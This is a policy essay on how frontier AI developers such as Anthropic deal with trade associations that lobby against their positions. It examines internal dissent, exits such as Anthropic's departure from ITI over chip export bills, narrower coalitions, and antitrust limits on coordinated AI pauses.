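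The association also has to guess how likely the developer is to leave, and it will probably guess low if the developer has threatened to leave before and stayed. Staff may worry that one concession will encourage other members to make threats. But losing a frontier developer's name could hurt the association more than the lost dues alone. Members can also trade across issues, for example by supporting a rival's position on taxes in return for the rival's neutrality on a safety bill.

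Research suggests that trade associations may be able to stay neutral when their members are divided. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith used the US Chamber of Commerce's positions to identify issues on which business was united, because the Chamber tends to avoid issues that seriously divide its members. But one company's objection may not count as a serious division. ITI lobbied against the three chip bills even though Anthropic supported them.

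Finally, the example leaves out legislators. An association needs their goodwill as well as its members' dues, and legislators can push it toward a compromise its members would never have reached on their own.

### How the Internet Association came to support SESTA

The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook, Amazon and other online companies, changed sides on a major bill in 2017. The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA) would have let trafficking victims sue websites that knowingly facilitated the crime. Section 230, a 1996 law, had protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted.

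When senators introduced the bill in August, the Internet Association's *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act* called it "overly broad" and predicted frivolous lawsuits. Gizmodo later described the largest companies as opposing the bill "under the cover of" the association. In September the association's general counsel, Abigail Slater, testified against the bill on behalf of more than 40 members, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*. After the hearing, however, the association stressed that it wanted to work with senators on better language.

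On November 3 the Internet Association endorsed an amended version of the bill. Its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise To The Stop Enabling Sex* thanked the sponsors for "important changes." Consumer Watchdog's *Internet Companies Drop Opposition To Bill Targeting Online Sex Trafficking* describes the changes. Companies had feared that courts would read the phrase "by any means" too broadly, so senators limited the definition to knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking. State prosecutors would also have to meet the federal standard rather than their own states' definitions.

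#### How much Facebook's position mattered

One explanation is that Facebook gave way first. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) quotes two reports from about a year later. The New York Times reported that Facebook "broke ranks" hoping to repair its relations with both parties. Bloomberg reported that Facebook's policy staff had argued against the bill, but its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, decided to support it after women in Washington lobbied her. According to Bloomberg, the shift crippled the industry's united front.

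Axios' *Why Google and Facebook folded on sex-trafficking bill*, published days after the deal, describes a less active role for Facebook. Google fought hard and proposed changes that the sponsors rejected, including a requirement for the Justice Department to approve cases brought by state attorneys general. Facebook pushed back less and did little active lobbying near the end. Senators from both parties were demanding a deal, and the companies were facing two days of hostile hearings about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Some people in the industry thought the original bill might pass without a compromise.

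Facebook's change of position probably made it harder for the association to keep fighting, since few associations can easily campaign against a bill that one of their largest members no longer opposes. But neither Techdirt nor Axios describes Facebook asking the association to change sides, and the senators' pressure might have been enough on its own. The case is decent evidence that a divided association can reverse its position, but weak evidence that a member can cause the reversal by arguing privately.

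The association also reversed its position only after senators changed the bill. A developer that wants to move its association might therefore benefit from negotiating with legislators too. For example, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber listed their demands on SB 53. A member that supported the bill could have asked its author which demands were acceptable, and then asked TechNet to go neutral in return for those changes.

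#### The opposition continued elsewhere

Other groups didn't follow the Internet Association. Axios reported that Engine, which represents smaller internet companies, still thought the amended bill could backfire. The Register's *Google Lobbies Hard to Derail New US Privacy Laws* credits NetChoice with helping to amend the House version, FOSTA, in a way that basically removed the change to Section 230.

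In December the Internet Association also endorsed an amended House text, in its *Statement In Support Of Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex* (2017). NetChoice's success didn't last. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that by March 2018 the legislation again limited websites' immunity, and that Facebook and the Internet Association supported it while other companies and associations objected.

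A developer that belongs to several associations may have to win the same argument several times. Persuading one association to take a neutral position on a bill might achieve little if the others kept opposing it.

Facebook's support for the bill may also have been self-interested. Techdirt heard from executives at smaller companies who suspected that Facebook wanted a liability that it could afford and its competitors couldn't. EFF, a digital rights group, made a similar argument about the association's large members when the association endorsed SESTA.

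### What outsiders can learn from private voice

The main objection to arguing from inside is that outsiders can't see it. A company might change its association's position and get no credit, while another could do nothing and claim to be fighting hard in private. Facebook's case supports this objection, because the public learned of the split between Sandberg and the policy staff only through leaks a year later. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026), which includes ITI's statement on Anthropic's departure, mentions no earlier objection from the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic argued and lost or barely argued.

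Observers who can't see a developer's private arguments can sometimes learn about its sincerity from the association's positions. Suppose an association goes neutral on 30% of bills when a developer privately pushes for neutrality and on 10% when it doesn't, and that all sincere developers push and no others do. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the developer is sincere should become 75% confident if the association goes neutral on a bill and 44% confident if it doesn't.

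This works only if the observer can connect the result to the developer. If other members also wanted neutrality, the chance of the association going neutral might have been 40% without the developer's help and 50% with it. Neutrality would then raise the observer's estimate to only 56%. In a large association, a developer will rarely gain much credibility this way.

A developer that stays in the association can make its dissent visible to a few people who matter, for example by telling a bill's author directly that the association doesn't speak for it. It can also put its objection in writing, so that it has a document it could release later. Until then, the public would have only the company's word that it had objected, unless the association published members' reservations.

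#### The cost of going public

Publicity can make a developer's dissent more credible but less effective. In the bargaining example, suppose that publicly promising to leave if the association refuses raises the developer's probability of leaving from 0.5 to 0.8. Refusing now costs the association $160,000. But the other two members don't want to appear to have lost a public fight, so each becomes more likely to leave if the association goes neutral. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, neutrality costs $120,000 and the association still agrees. If it rises to 0.3, neutrality costs $180,000 and the association refuses a request it would have granted in private.

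A developer that mainly wants the bill to pass should usually start by dissenting in private, because it can't make a public dispute private again. But it should set the association a deadline that leaves time for a public statement before the committee vote.

A developer that mainly needs the trust of legislators or its own staff has less reason to keep its dissent private. Even private dissent that succeeds may not earn that trust, because those people will have seen only the developer's name on the association's member list.

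### When voice becomes an excuse for staying

Hirschman described how internal dissent can become harmless. Some officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration had doubts about the Vietnam War, and their colleagues let them act as the official critics. Everyone knew what the critics would say and could discount it in advance. By agreeing to stay on the team, the critics also gave up their strongest source of influence, the threat to resign in protest.

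Arguing can also become its own reward. In a later essay, Hirschman wrote that people normally treat voice as a chore, but that it can occasionally become "a highly desired end in itself". He was thinking of mass protests in 1970. In a company, the attraction would be more mundane, such as a lobbyist's enjoyment of a seat on an important committee, but it could keep the company arguing long after it stopped expecting results.

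Staff, directors and outside critics can look for several signs that this has happened:

- The company says that it "engages" with its association but can't name a bill, a request and a date.
- Nobody at the association has heard what would make the company leave, or the company has let its own deadline pass without doing anything.
- Its requests get smaller after each refusal. It asks for neutrality one year and for politer wording the next.
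- After two or three legislative sessions, it can't point to a letter that the association dropped or softened. A single defeat proves little, since every member loses some arguments.
- When someone asks what its influence has achieved, it talks about legal support and introductions to officials. Those can be good reasons to stay, but they aren't evidence of influence.
- It treats every new disagreement as further proof that it has to stay.

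The last sign is the hardest to judge, because the company may be right that it prevents some harm by staying. But the more harm an association might do, the more there is to prevent, so this reasoning could justify staying in any association, however bad it became. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* warns that remaining in a group that is too unjust makes a member complicit. A company that says it is limiting the damage should be able to tell its board which of the association's positions would have been worse without it, even if confidentiality stops it from telling the public.

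## Leaving an association or never joining

On September 3, 2026, ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to strip three bills on chip exports from the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Anthropic supported all three. Five days later, Curi reported that Anthropic was ending its ITI membership. This is the clearest break so far between a frontier developer and a broad technology association, but the dispute was over who may buy advanced chips and chipmaking machines. None of the three bills would regulate how a developer tests or releases its models.

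### The three chip bills

The US government already limits the AI chips that China can buy, but mostly through regulations that an administration can loosen without Congress's approval. Supporters of the bills wanted to make the limits harder to undo.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in chip sales similar to its role in arms sales. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version on April 30. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, the bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify each sale and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a license. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, says a sale must not help an adversary's military or reduce the US chip supply.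 Trusted American companies could export to allies more quickly.

The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported in January that the ban would last at least two years. Negotiators later cut this to 18 months, which ITI called "an eternity". Curi describes the 18 months as the time Congress would have to review a sale, but seems to have confused the review with the ban, since other accounts put the review at 30 days.

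To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, after approving AI OVERWATCH 42 to 2.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026) reports that allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. Negotiators softened the rules on repairs, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. Even the softer version could be expensive for ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

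### ITI's reasons and its claim of consensus

ITI argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets. Flynn had made the same argument to senators about the Chip Security Act in June. A year earlier, ITI had opposed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. In a letter of September 8, 2025, ITI (2025) called that bill overly broad and warned that it would complicate export licensing and strain the Commerce Department office that handles licenses. AI OVERWATCH would also give that office more work, so the objection about strain still has some force.

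The White House made a different argument against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported in February that the White House had sided with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in arguing that China will find it harder to overtake the US in chips if it depends on American technology. Amodei was lobbying Congress that month for the opposite policy, seven months before Anthropic left ITI.

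Responding to Anthropic's departure, ITI's spokesperson said its members were "aligned" in thinking the bills would undermine "the American tech stack", meaning the chips, software and services that US companies sell abroad. But in the same statement, the spokesperson confirmed that a member had just left because it disagreed. ITI may have meant that a large majority opposed the bills, or that few members objected when staff circulated a draft. Curi's report includes no statement from other members, so it is unclear whether Google and OpenAI wanted the letter or simply let it go out.

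Nvidia's own resistance seems to have softened within three months. On November 30 it announced that some cloud companies outside the US would have to run software that can track its chips for government audits. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks accused Huang of claiming to support a measure that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against. Nvidia was under investigation by then and had good reason to appear cooperative. Still, a consensus in September may not match what even the most affected member says in public by December.

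### What happened to the bills

All three bills were in the Senate's version of the NDAA well before Anthropic left. Banks's office announced on July 14 that his bill was in (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Rocco reported that the other two would be in the same package of amendments (*Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

The NDAA was in more trouble than usual. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's. Most Democrats were protesting against the war in Iran. The chip bills also had powerful opponents. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed them, even though it had given senators technical help with the text. Three conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking them to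 keep the bills in the NDAA.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. Congress hadn't yet passed the defense bill on December 5, but the chip measures were likely to become law with it. The GAIN AI Act had been in a similar position a year earlier, but lawmakers dropped it just before releasing the final text. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a victory for Nvidia.

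Anthropic's departure probably contributed little to this result. The bills had almost unanimous support in committee, and Scott endorsed them on the day of the hearing with Huang. At that hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At most, Anthropic's departure made it harder for ITI to present its letter as the view of the whole industry.

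### What an observer can learn from the departure

Anthropic's exit does well on most of the five checks for credible dissent. Anthropic left before the Senate returned from recess on September 14, while the NDAA was still waiting for a floor vote. The disagreement concerned three named bills and one named association. ITI confirmed the reason, which is more convincing than Anthropic's word alone because ITI had no motive to flatter a departing member. Once any notice period ended, Anthropic's dues would also stop funding ITI's lobbying against the bills. Anthropic could rejoin later, but doing so would be embarrassing if ITI hadn't changed.

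It is harder to judge what Anthropic lost by leaving ITI. ITI had backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, and Anthropic left before the appeals court in Washington ruled. The court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, and CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) criticized the decision, although Anthropic isn't known to be a CCIA member. So Anthropic could leave ITI without losing all of the industry's support. ITI's help may have been worth more than CCIA's, especially if the case continued.

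Leaving an association over one policy may also not be evidence of a developer's sincerity on another. Suppose that 30% of developers that want chip controls would leave ITI over them, compared with 5% of developers that don't. An observer who starts out 50% confident that Anthropic wants chip controls should become 86% confident after the exit. But if developers that want strict rules for their own models are just as likely to leave over chips as developers that don't, an observer who is 50% confident that Anthropic wants those rules should stay at 50%.

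The true figure is probably slightly higher than 50%, because the exit shows that Anthropic will give up an association's help over policy. It isn't much higher, because Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

A skeptic could even argue that the exit counts against Anthropic because it suggests that the company cares more about chips than about safety laws. Anthropic stayed in ITI after the association praised the draft preemption bill in June, but left after it opposed the chip bills in September.

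The two disputes differed in ways that weaken this argument. The June bill was an early draft that still had to go through committee, while the chip bills were already in a package that Congress passes every year. ITI's and Anthropic's positions on preemption also partly overlapped, whereas ITI wanted all three chip bills removed, which left nothing to negotiate. The skeptic's reading would be much stronger if an association lobbied to remove strict frontier rules from a bill about to pass and Anthropic remained a member.

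### Leaving one association and staying in another

Anthropic may still belong to TechNet. If so, it left one association over chips but still pays dues to another that opposed SB 1047 and asked for changes to SB 53.

A selective exit like this doesn't reliably show which issue matters most to a company, because some memberships are more valuable than others. Suppose a developer rates the harm of lending its name and dues to ITI's lobbying against the chip bills at 6 units, and the value of ITI's services at 4. For TechNet, which lobbies on state safety laws, it rates the harm at 8 and the value at 9. The developer will leave ITI and stay in TechNet, even though it objects more to TechNet's lobbying.

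A company could exploit this uncertainty by publicly leaving an association it barely uses while staying in others that lobby for the same things. This is easy because technology associations overlap. For example, ITI and TechNet both backed Senator Cruz's AI framework, so a company that belonged to both and left only ITI over the framework would still be supporting it through its TechNet dues. Anthropic's dues still support lobbying against the three chip bills if it belongs to another association that opposes them, but TechNet's position on the bills is unclear.

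An observer should be most suspicious when a company leaves one association over its position on an issue but stays in another that takes the same position. The company can consistently stay in a group that has no position on that issue. If a group opposes the company on a different issue, staying is a separate choice that the company should be able to defend.

### What other associations did after members left

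The best-known exits from an American business association came in 2009, when the US Chamber of Commerce was fighting climate regulation. The House had passed a bill in June to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also preparing a finding that these gases endanger public health, which would allow it to regulate them. In August a Chamber official called for a public hearing on the science and compared the hearing to the 1925 Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution.

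Three utilities, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, announced in late September 2009 that they were leaving the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and Apple resigned on October 5. The Chamber's president, Thomas Donohue, replied that Apple hadn't taken the time to understand the Chamber's position. In November the Chamber took a friendlier tone and welcomed an outline for a climate bill from Senators John Kerry and Lindsey Graham. But it never accepted the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and early in 2010 it asked a federal court to overturn it. The Senate abandoned the emissions cap that July. The Chamber lost in court in 2012, and it didn't endorse a market-based approach to cutting emissions until 2021.

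Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but remained a member to argue from inside. At least in the short run, staying achieved no more for Nike than leaving did for Apple. The Chamber had hundreds of thousands of members, so it could disappoint a few famous ones without much harm, whether they left or stayed to argue.

In January 2024, Snap, the maker of Snapchat, endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Its trade association, NetChoice, opposed the bill on free speech grounds. Snap later reportedly left NetChoice, although the timing doesn't prove that the bill was the reason.

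NetChoice kept opposing the bill and suing states over similar laws. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, as part of a larger package, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Snap's exit is better evidence of sincerity than it might seem, because a company that leaves NetChoice gives up the protection of court orders that cover only NetChoice's members, while the laws still apply to it.

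An association can lose so many members that it closes. The Internet Association, which had endorsed SESTA in 2017, shut down at the end of 2021 after companies including Microsoft and Uber left. Its members had disagreed over competition policy because some wanted tougher rules for the others. But the industry's lobbying continued because the largest companies already belonged to other groups.

None of the associations in these cases quickly adopted the position of the members that left. But the cases are few and well known, and when an association quietly changes course to keep a member, there is no exit to study. The cases are therefore better evidence of how associations behave after a threat to leave has failed than of how well such threats work.

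### Whether leaving makes an association more extreme

The strongest practical objection to leaving is that the association loses one of its moderates and can become less willing to accept safety laws. Suppose five companies sit on an association's board, and the strictest laws they would accept rate 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they decide by majority vote, the board will accept laws rated up to 4. If the company with a limit of 9 leaves and one with a limit of 2 takes its seat, the board's limit falls to 2.

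In a large association, the effect of leaving depends on how close the vote is. Under DIGITALEUROPE's rules, 27 opponents out of 80 members are just enough to stop a common position. If one of them leaves, the remaining 26 make up 32.9% of the 79 members, which is below the one-third they need, and the association issues the position. If only three members had objected, one departure would not change the outcome.

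The objection that leaving gives up influence assumes that the departing member had some. ITI asked Congress to strip the chip bills while Anthropic was still a member. If Anthropic was moderating ITI's position on chips, the effect was too small to see from outside. Anthropic might have had more influence on other issues, and it gave that up too when it left. ITI will still take positions on frontier AI, but without the member that asked for the strictest federal rules.

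ITI still has a potential moderate in OpenAI, which supported independent audits in the FRONTIER Act a week after Anthropic's exit became public. If OpenAI argues for audits inside ITI, the association may not become much more hostile to them. But OpenAI also opposed the evaluations in Massachusetts, so it would be a weaker substitute for Anthropic on the strictest proposals.

A departure can also reduce an association's authority. With Google and OpenAI as members, ITI could still claim in September to represent frontier developers, but that would be much harder if they left too. A more uniform association may therefore take more extreme positions but persuade fewer legislators. Which effect is larger depends mainly on who else leaves.

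Leaving one association may also give a company more influence in another. A company that has left ITI has already shown TechNet that it can leave an association. If this raises TechNet's estimate of the chance that Anthropic will leave over a refused request from 10% to 40%, TechNet's expected loss from refusing rises from $20,000 to $80,000 of a $200,000 annual fee. This would help Anthropic only if it were still a TechNet member and asked for something specific.

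These replies are stronger than the objection for a company that has had no success from inside the association. A company that can show it has stopped or softened letters has more to lose by leaving, and so do the people its preferred laws would protect.

### Never joining

A developer that never joins an association goes without many of the same services as one that leaves, but outsiders learn less from its absence. A company that paid $300,000 a year in dues evidently thought membership was worth at least that much, so when it leaves, observers know roughly what it gave up. A company that never joined may have disliked the association's lobbying, but it may also have been too small to afford the dues or had no interest in lobbying.

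Suppose 60 of 100 sincere developers stay out of an association, and 45 of 100 insincere ones stay out for other reasons. Knowing only that a developer isn't a member should raise an observer's confidence in its sincerity from 50% to 57%. The evidence would be stronger if the developer announced that it had turned down an invitation because of the association's position on a named bill, especially if it did so before the vote. Even then, the developer wouldn't be giving up existing relationships or a committee seat.

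Staying out, however, is a very effective way for a developer to avoid contradicting itself. The association can't use the developer's name or dues to oppose a bill the developer supports. The developer also doesn't need to explain why it stayed through one dispute and left over the next.

The disadvantages of being outside an association are mostly practical, and they matter more to a small developer, which might struggle to learn about a bill in a distant state before its hearing. A nonmember can still cooperate with the association on particular issues, for example by signing a joint letter on energy permits.

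Joining also ends a developer's chance to negotiate the terms of its membership. An association that wants a famous AI company as a member has a reason to make concessions. The developer could make its membership conditional on a written carve-out for frontier models, or at least on a promise that the association will tell legislators when the developer disagrees. If the association refused, the developer would have lost little and would have learned, before paying dues, how much its objections were likely to count.

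## Forming a narrower coalition

A developer that disagrees with its association can also join or build a smaller group whose members agree on more. It can do this after leaving the association or while it still pays dues. By December 2026, frontier developers had three quite different groups to choose from:

- **A technical body**, the Frontier Model Forum, where developers share safety research and warnings.
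- **A self-regulator**, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write safety standards for the companies that build the most advanced models.
- **An advocacy alliance**, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards with money from Anthropic and other donors.

Of the three groups, only Public First Action exists to change laws, so a developer that relies on either of the others still has no group lobbying for the bills it supports.

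### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. The founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside researchers who develop such tests. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying new capabilities in their models.

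When the forum launched, an OpenAI spokesperson said the forum wouldn't lobby governments. This makes it easier for Meta and Anthropic to belong to the same group, since they don't have to agree on any law. Staying out of lobbying also helps the forum's technical work. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission concluded that the American Petroleum Institute couldn't reliably set drilling safety standards while it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist.

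But the policy also means that membership reveals almost nothing about which laws a company wants, since even a developer that opposes every safety bill can benefit from hearing about a rival's security flaw.

### A self-regulator without a government behind it

The Standards Authority began as a proposal for a more official body. On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led organization that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organization would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

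The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and most firms that deal with the public must belong to it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry pays for FINRA, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

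#### The failed bid for government backing

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get a similar arrangement for AI. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. This account comes from *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information.

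The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. OpenAI confirmed the project on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

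#### What the authority would do

According to Li, the plan gives the authority four main jobs:

- It would support tests by outside evaluators before a developer releases a model.
- It would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- It would set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but several people in the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

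The largest gap in the plan for a Standards Authority is enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out how the authority would enforce its standards. FINRA can end a broker's career because the law requires firms to belong to it, whereas a developer could presumably quit the Standards Authority.

A private body would also lack some resources that only a government has. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists several, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in biological and nuclear defense. An evaluator needs at least some of these to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

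#### Who would belong

Li reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The authority would set its own capability threshold and could cover them later if their models reached it. The working group hadn't settled the rules for membership. Some people in the industry feared that competitors, especially open-model developers, would have little say in the standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a more basic concern, that companies and officials sometimes create a new organization mainly to respond to public worry.

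There was no public sign of a launch by early December. The White House task force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so if the authority opens in 2027, developers will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

### Public First Action and Leading the Future

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that Republican and Democratic strategists run together. Anthropic (2026) said the group would support policies including transparency rules for AI models, export controls on chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also oppose federal preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

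ITI's lobbying later in the year, which Anthropic's dues helped to fund, conflicted with two of these policies, on preemption and chip exports. The $20 million gift was almost certainly far larger than the dues. At a hypothetical $300,000 a year, it would cover more than 60 years of membership.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Many news organizations had assumed that the money would help elect candidates who favored AI safeguards. Federal law forbids government contractors to make political contributions, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked about that law.

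The gift could still help with elections indirectly. A nonprofit of this type can do some election work as long as that isn't its primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean less than half of its spending. If other donors gave it $30 million, it could spend just under $15 million on elections. If Anthropic then added $20 million for public education, the limit would rise to just under $25 million, even though none of Anthropic's money would buy a campaign ad. Transformer warned that the real limit could be much lower.

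The opposition had more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor weaker AI regulation, had disclosed $50 million in donations when Transformer published its article before the November midterms, and claimed to have raised $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The three super PACs allied with Public First Action had reported spending $3.48 million.

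The gift is a costly signal, because Anthropic can't get the $20 million back and a company that secretly wanted weak rules would be funding its own opponents. The signal is weaker on openness, because Anthropic went weeks without correcting politicians who wrongly expected its money to protect them at the polls. A company that sincerely wanted safety laws could also have seen an advantage in letting opponents overestimate its allies, so the silence isn't strong evidence of insincerity, but it is a good reason to ask for the terms of the next gift.

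### What a small group gains, and what it lacks

Small groups agree more easily, as Olson's work on collective action would suggest. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, three companies will all accept it 86% of the time, but 80 companies will do so less than 2% of the time. Broad associations cope by not requiring unanimity, or by choosing words so general that few members object.

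A small group can therefore take a more definite position. A letter from three frontier developers could name a bill, accept its audit requirement and explain how their own companies would comply. Legislators would also know whose view they were reading, which they couldn't tell from Flynn's testimony for ITI.

But a coalition of three developers would lack a broad association's reach. ITI represents 80 companies, many of which employ people in places where no AI laboratory has an office. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the associations' briefs were persuasive partly because they described the harm to contractors that used Claude. Other AI developers couldn't have made that argument nearly as well. A group of large AI developers is also badly placed to answer the complaint that a law would hurt startups.

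An advocacy alliance can make up for some of this by bringing in voters and civil society groups. Public First Action's ads, for example, asked New Jersey residents to call their congressman about AI safeguards. But such an alliance won't help a developer with a tax bill or a procurement dispute, so it is a poor substitute for an association's other services.

### Whether three rivals agree on enough

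Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agree on how to regulate AI, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). All three want outsiders to test frontier models before public release. They also want a single US-led body that can set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models that are too dangerous.

Their companies disagree about what should happen in the meantime and how strict the checks should be. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts evaluations, while Google and OpenAI opposed them. On preemption, OpenAI's June blueprint would copy state laws into federal law and stop states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic wants Congress to leave most state authority in place.

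The gap may have narrowed since then. On the day Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI capability, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But OpenAI hadn't chosen a first limit, and agreeing on specific limits is much harder than agreeing that limits are needed.

The three members could probably agree on auditors' qualifications and a common form for reporting incidents, because these would save each of them trouble. They would find it harder to agree on how often outsiders should evaluate them. If one member would accept three evaluations a year and another only one, a group that needs unanimity will settle on one a year.

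Opponents of a bill like the one in Massachusetts could then use that compromise against Anthropic by pointing out that it had already endorsed a standard with fewer evaluations. Anthropic could protect itself by insisting before it joins that the authority's standards are a minimum and that every member remains free to support stricter laws. Without such a clause, a narrow coalition could weaken Anthropic's dissent much as a broad association does.

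### Where antitrust law draws the line

Competitors can generally lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railroads that had campaigned for restrictions on trucking. The main exception is sham petitioning, in which a company uses the process itself, rather than its result, to harass a competitor. A joint letter from three developers in support of an audit law would therefore carry little antitrust risk.

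Private agreements get much less protection. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement not to develop or release products.

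How much risk the companies run depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
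| Each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Developers formally agree with one another to pause | High, because a court could treat it as a ban on output |

For a pause to work, companies would need firm commitments, ways to check on one another and penalties for cheating, but all of these would help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

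If a law required developers to stop at a certain threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because they would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement among themselves. A developer that wants a slower pace therefore has both legal and political reasons to campaign for a statute instead of a private deal.

The Standards Authority's planned work carries less antitrust risk than a pause, because courts usually apply the rule of reason to standard-setting. A 2004 law confirms this for standards bodies that have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal, and can spare them triple damages if they notify the government. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. FINRA's example is less reassuring than it seems, because the Standards Authority would have no supervisor equivalent to the SEC. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the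 Supreme Court allowed brokers to fix their commission rates because the SEC had authority over those rates.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs call this an agreement to develop AI more slowly, and they say it would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

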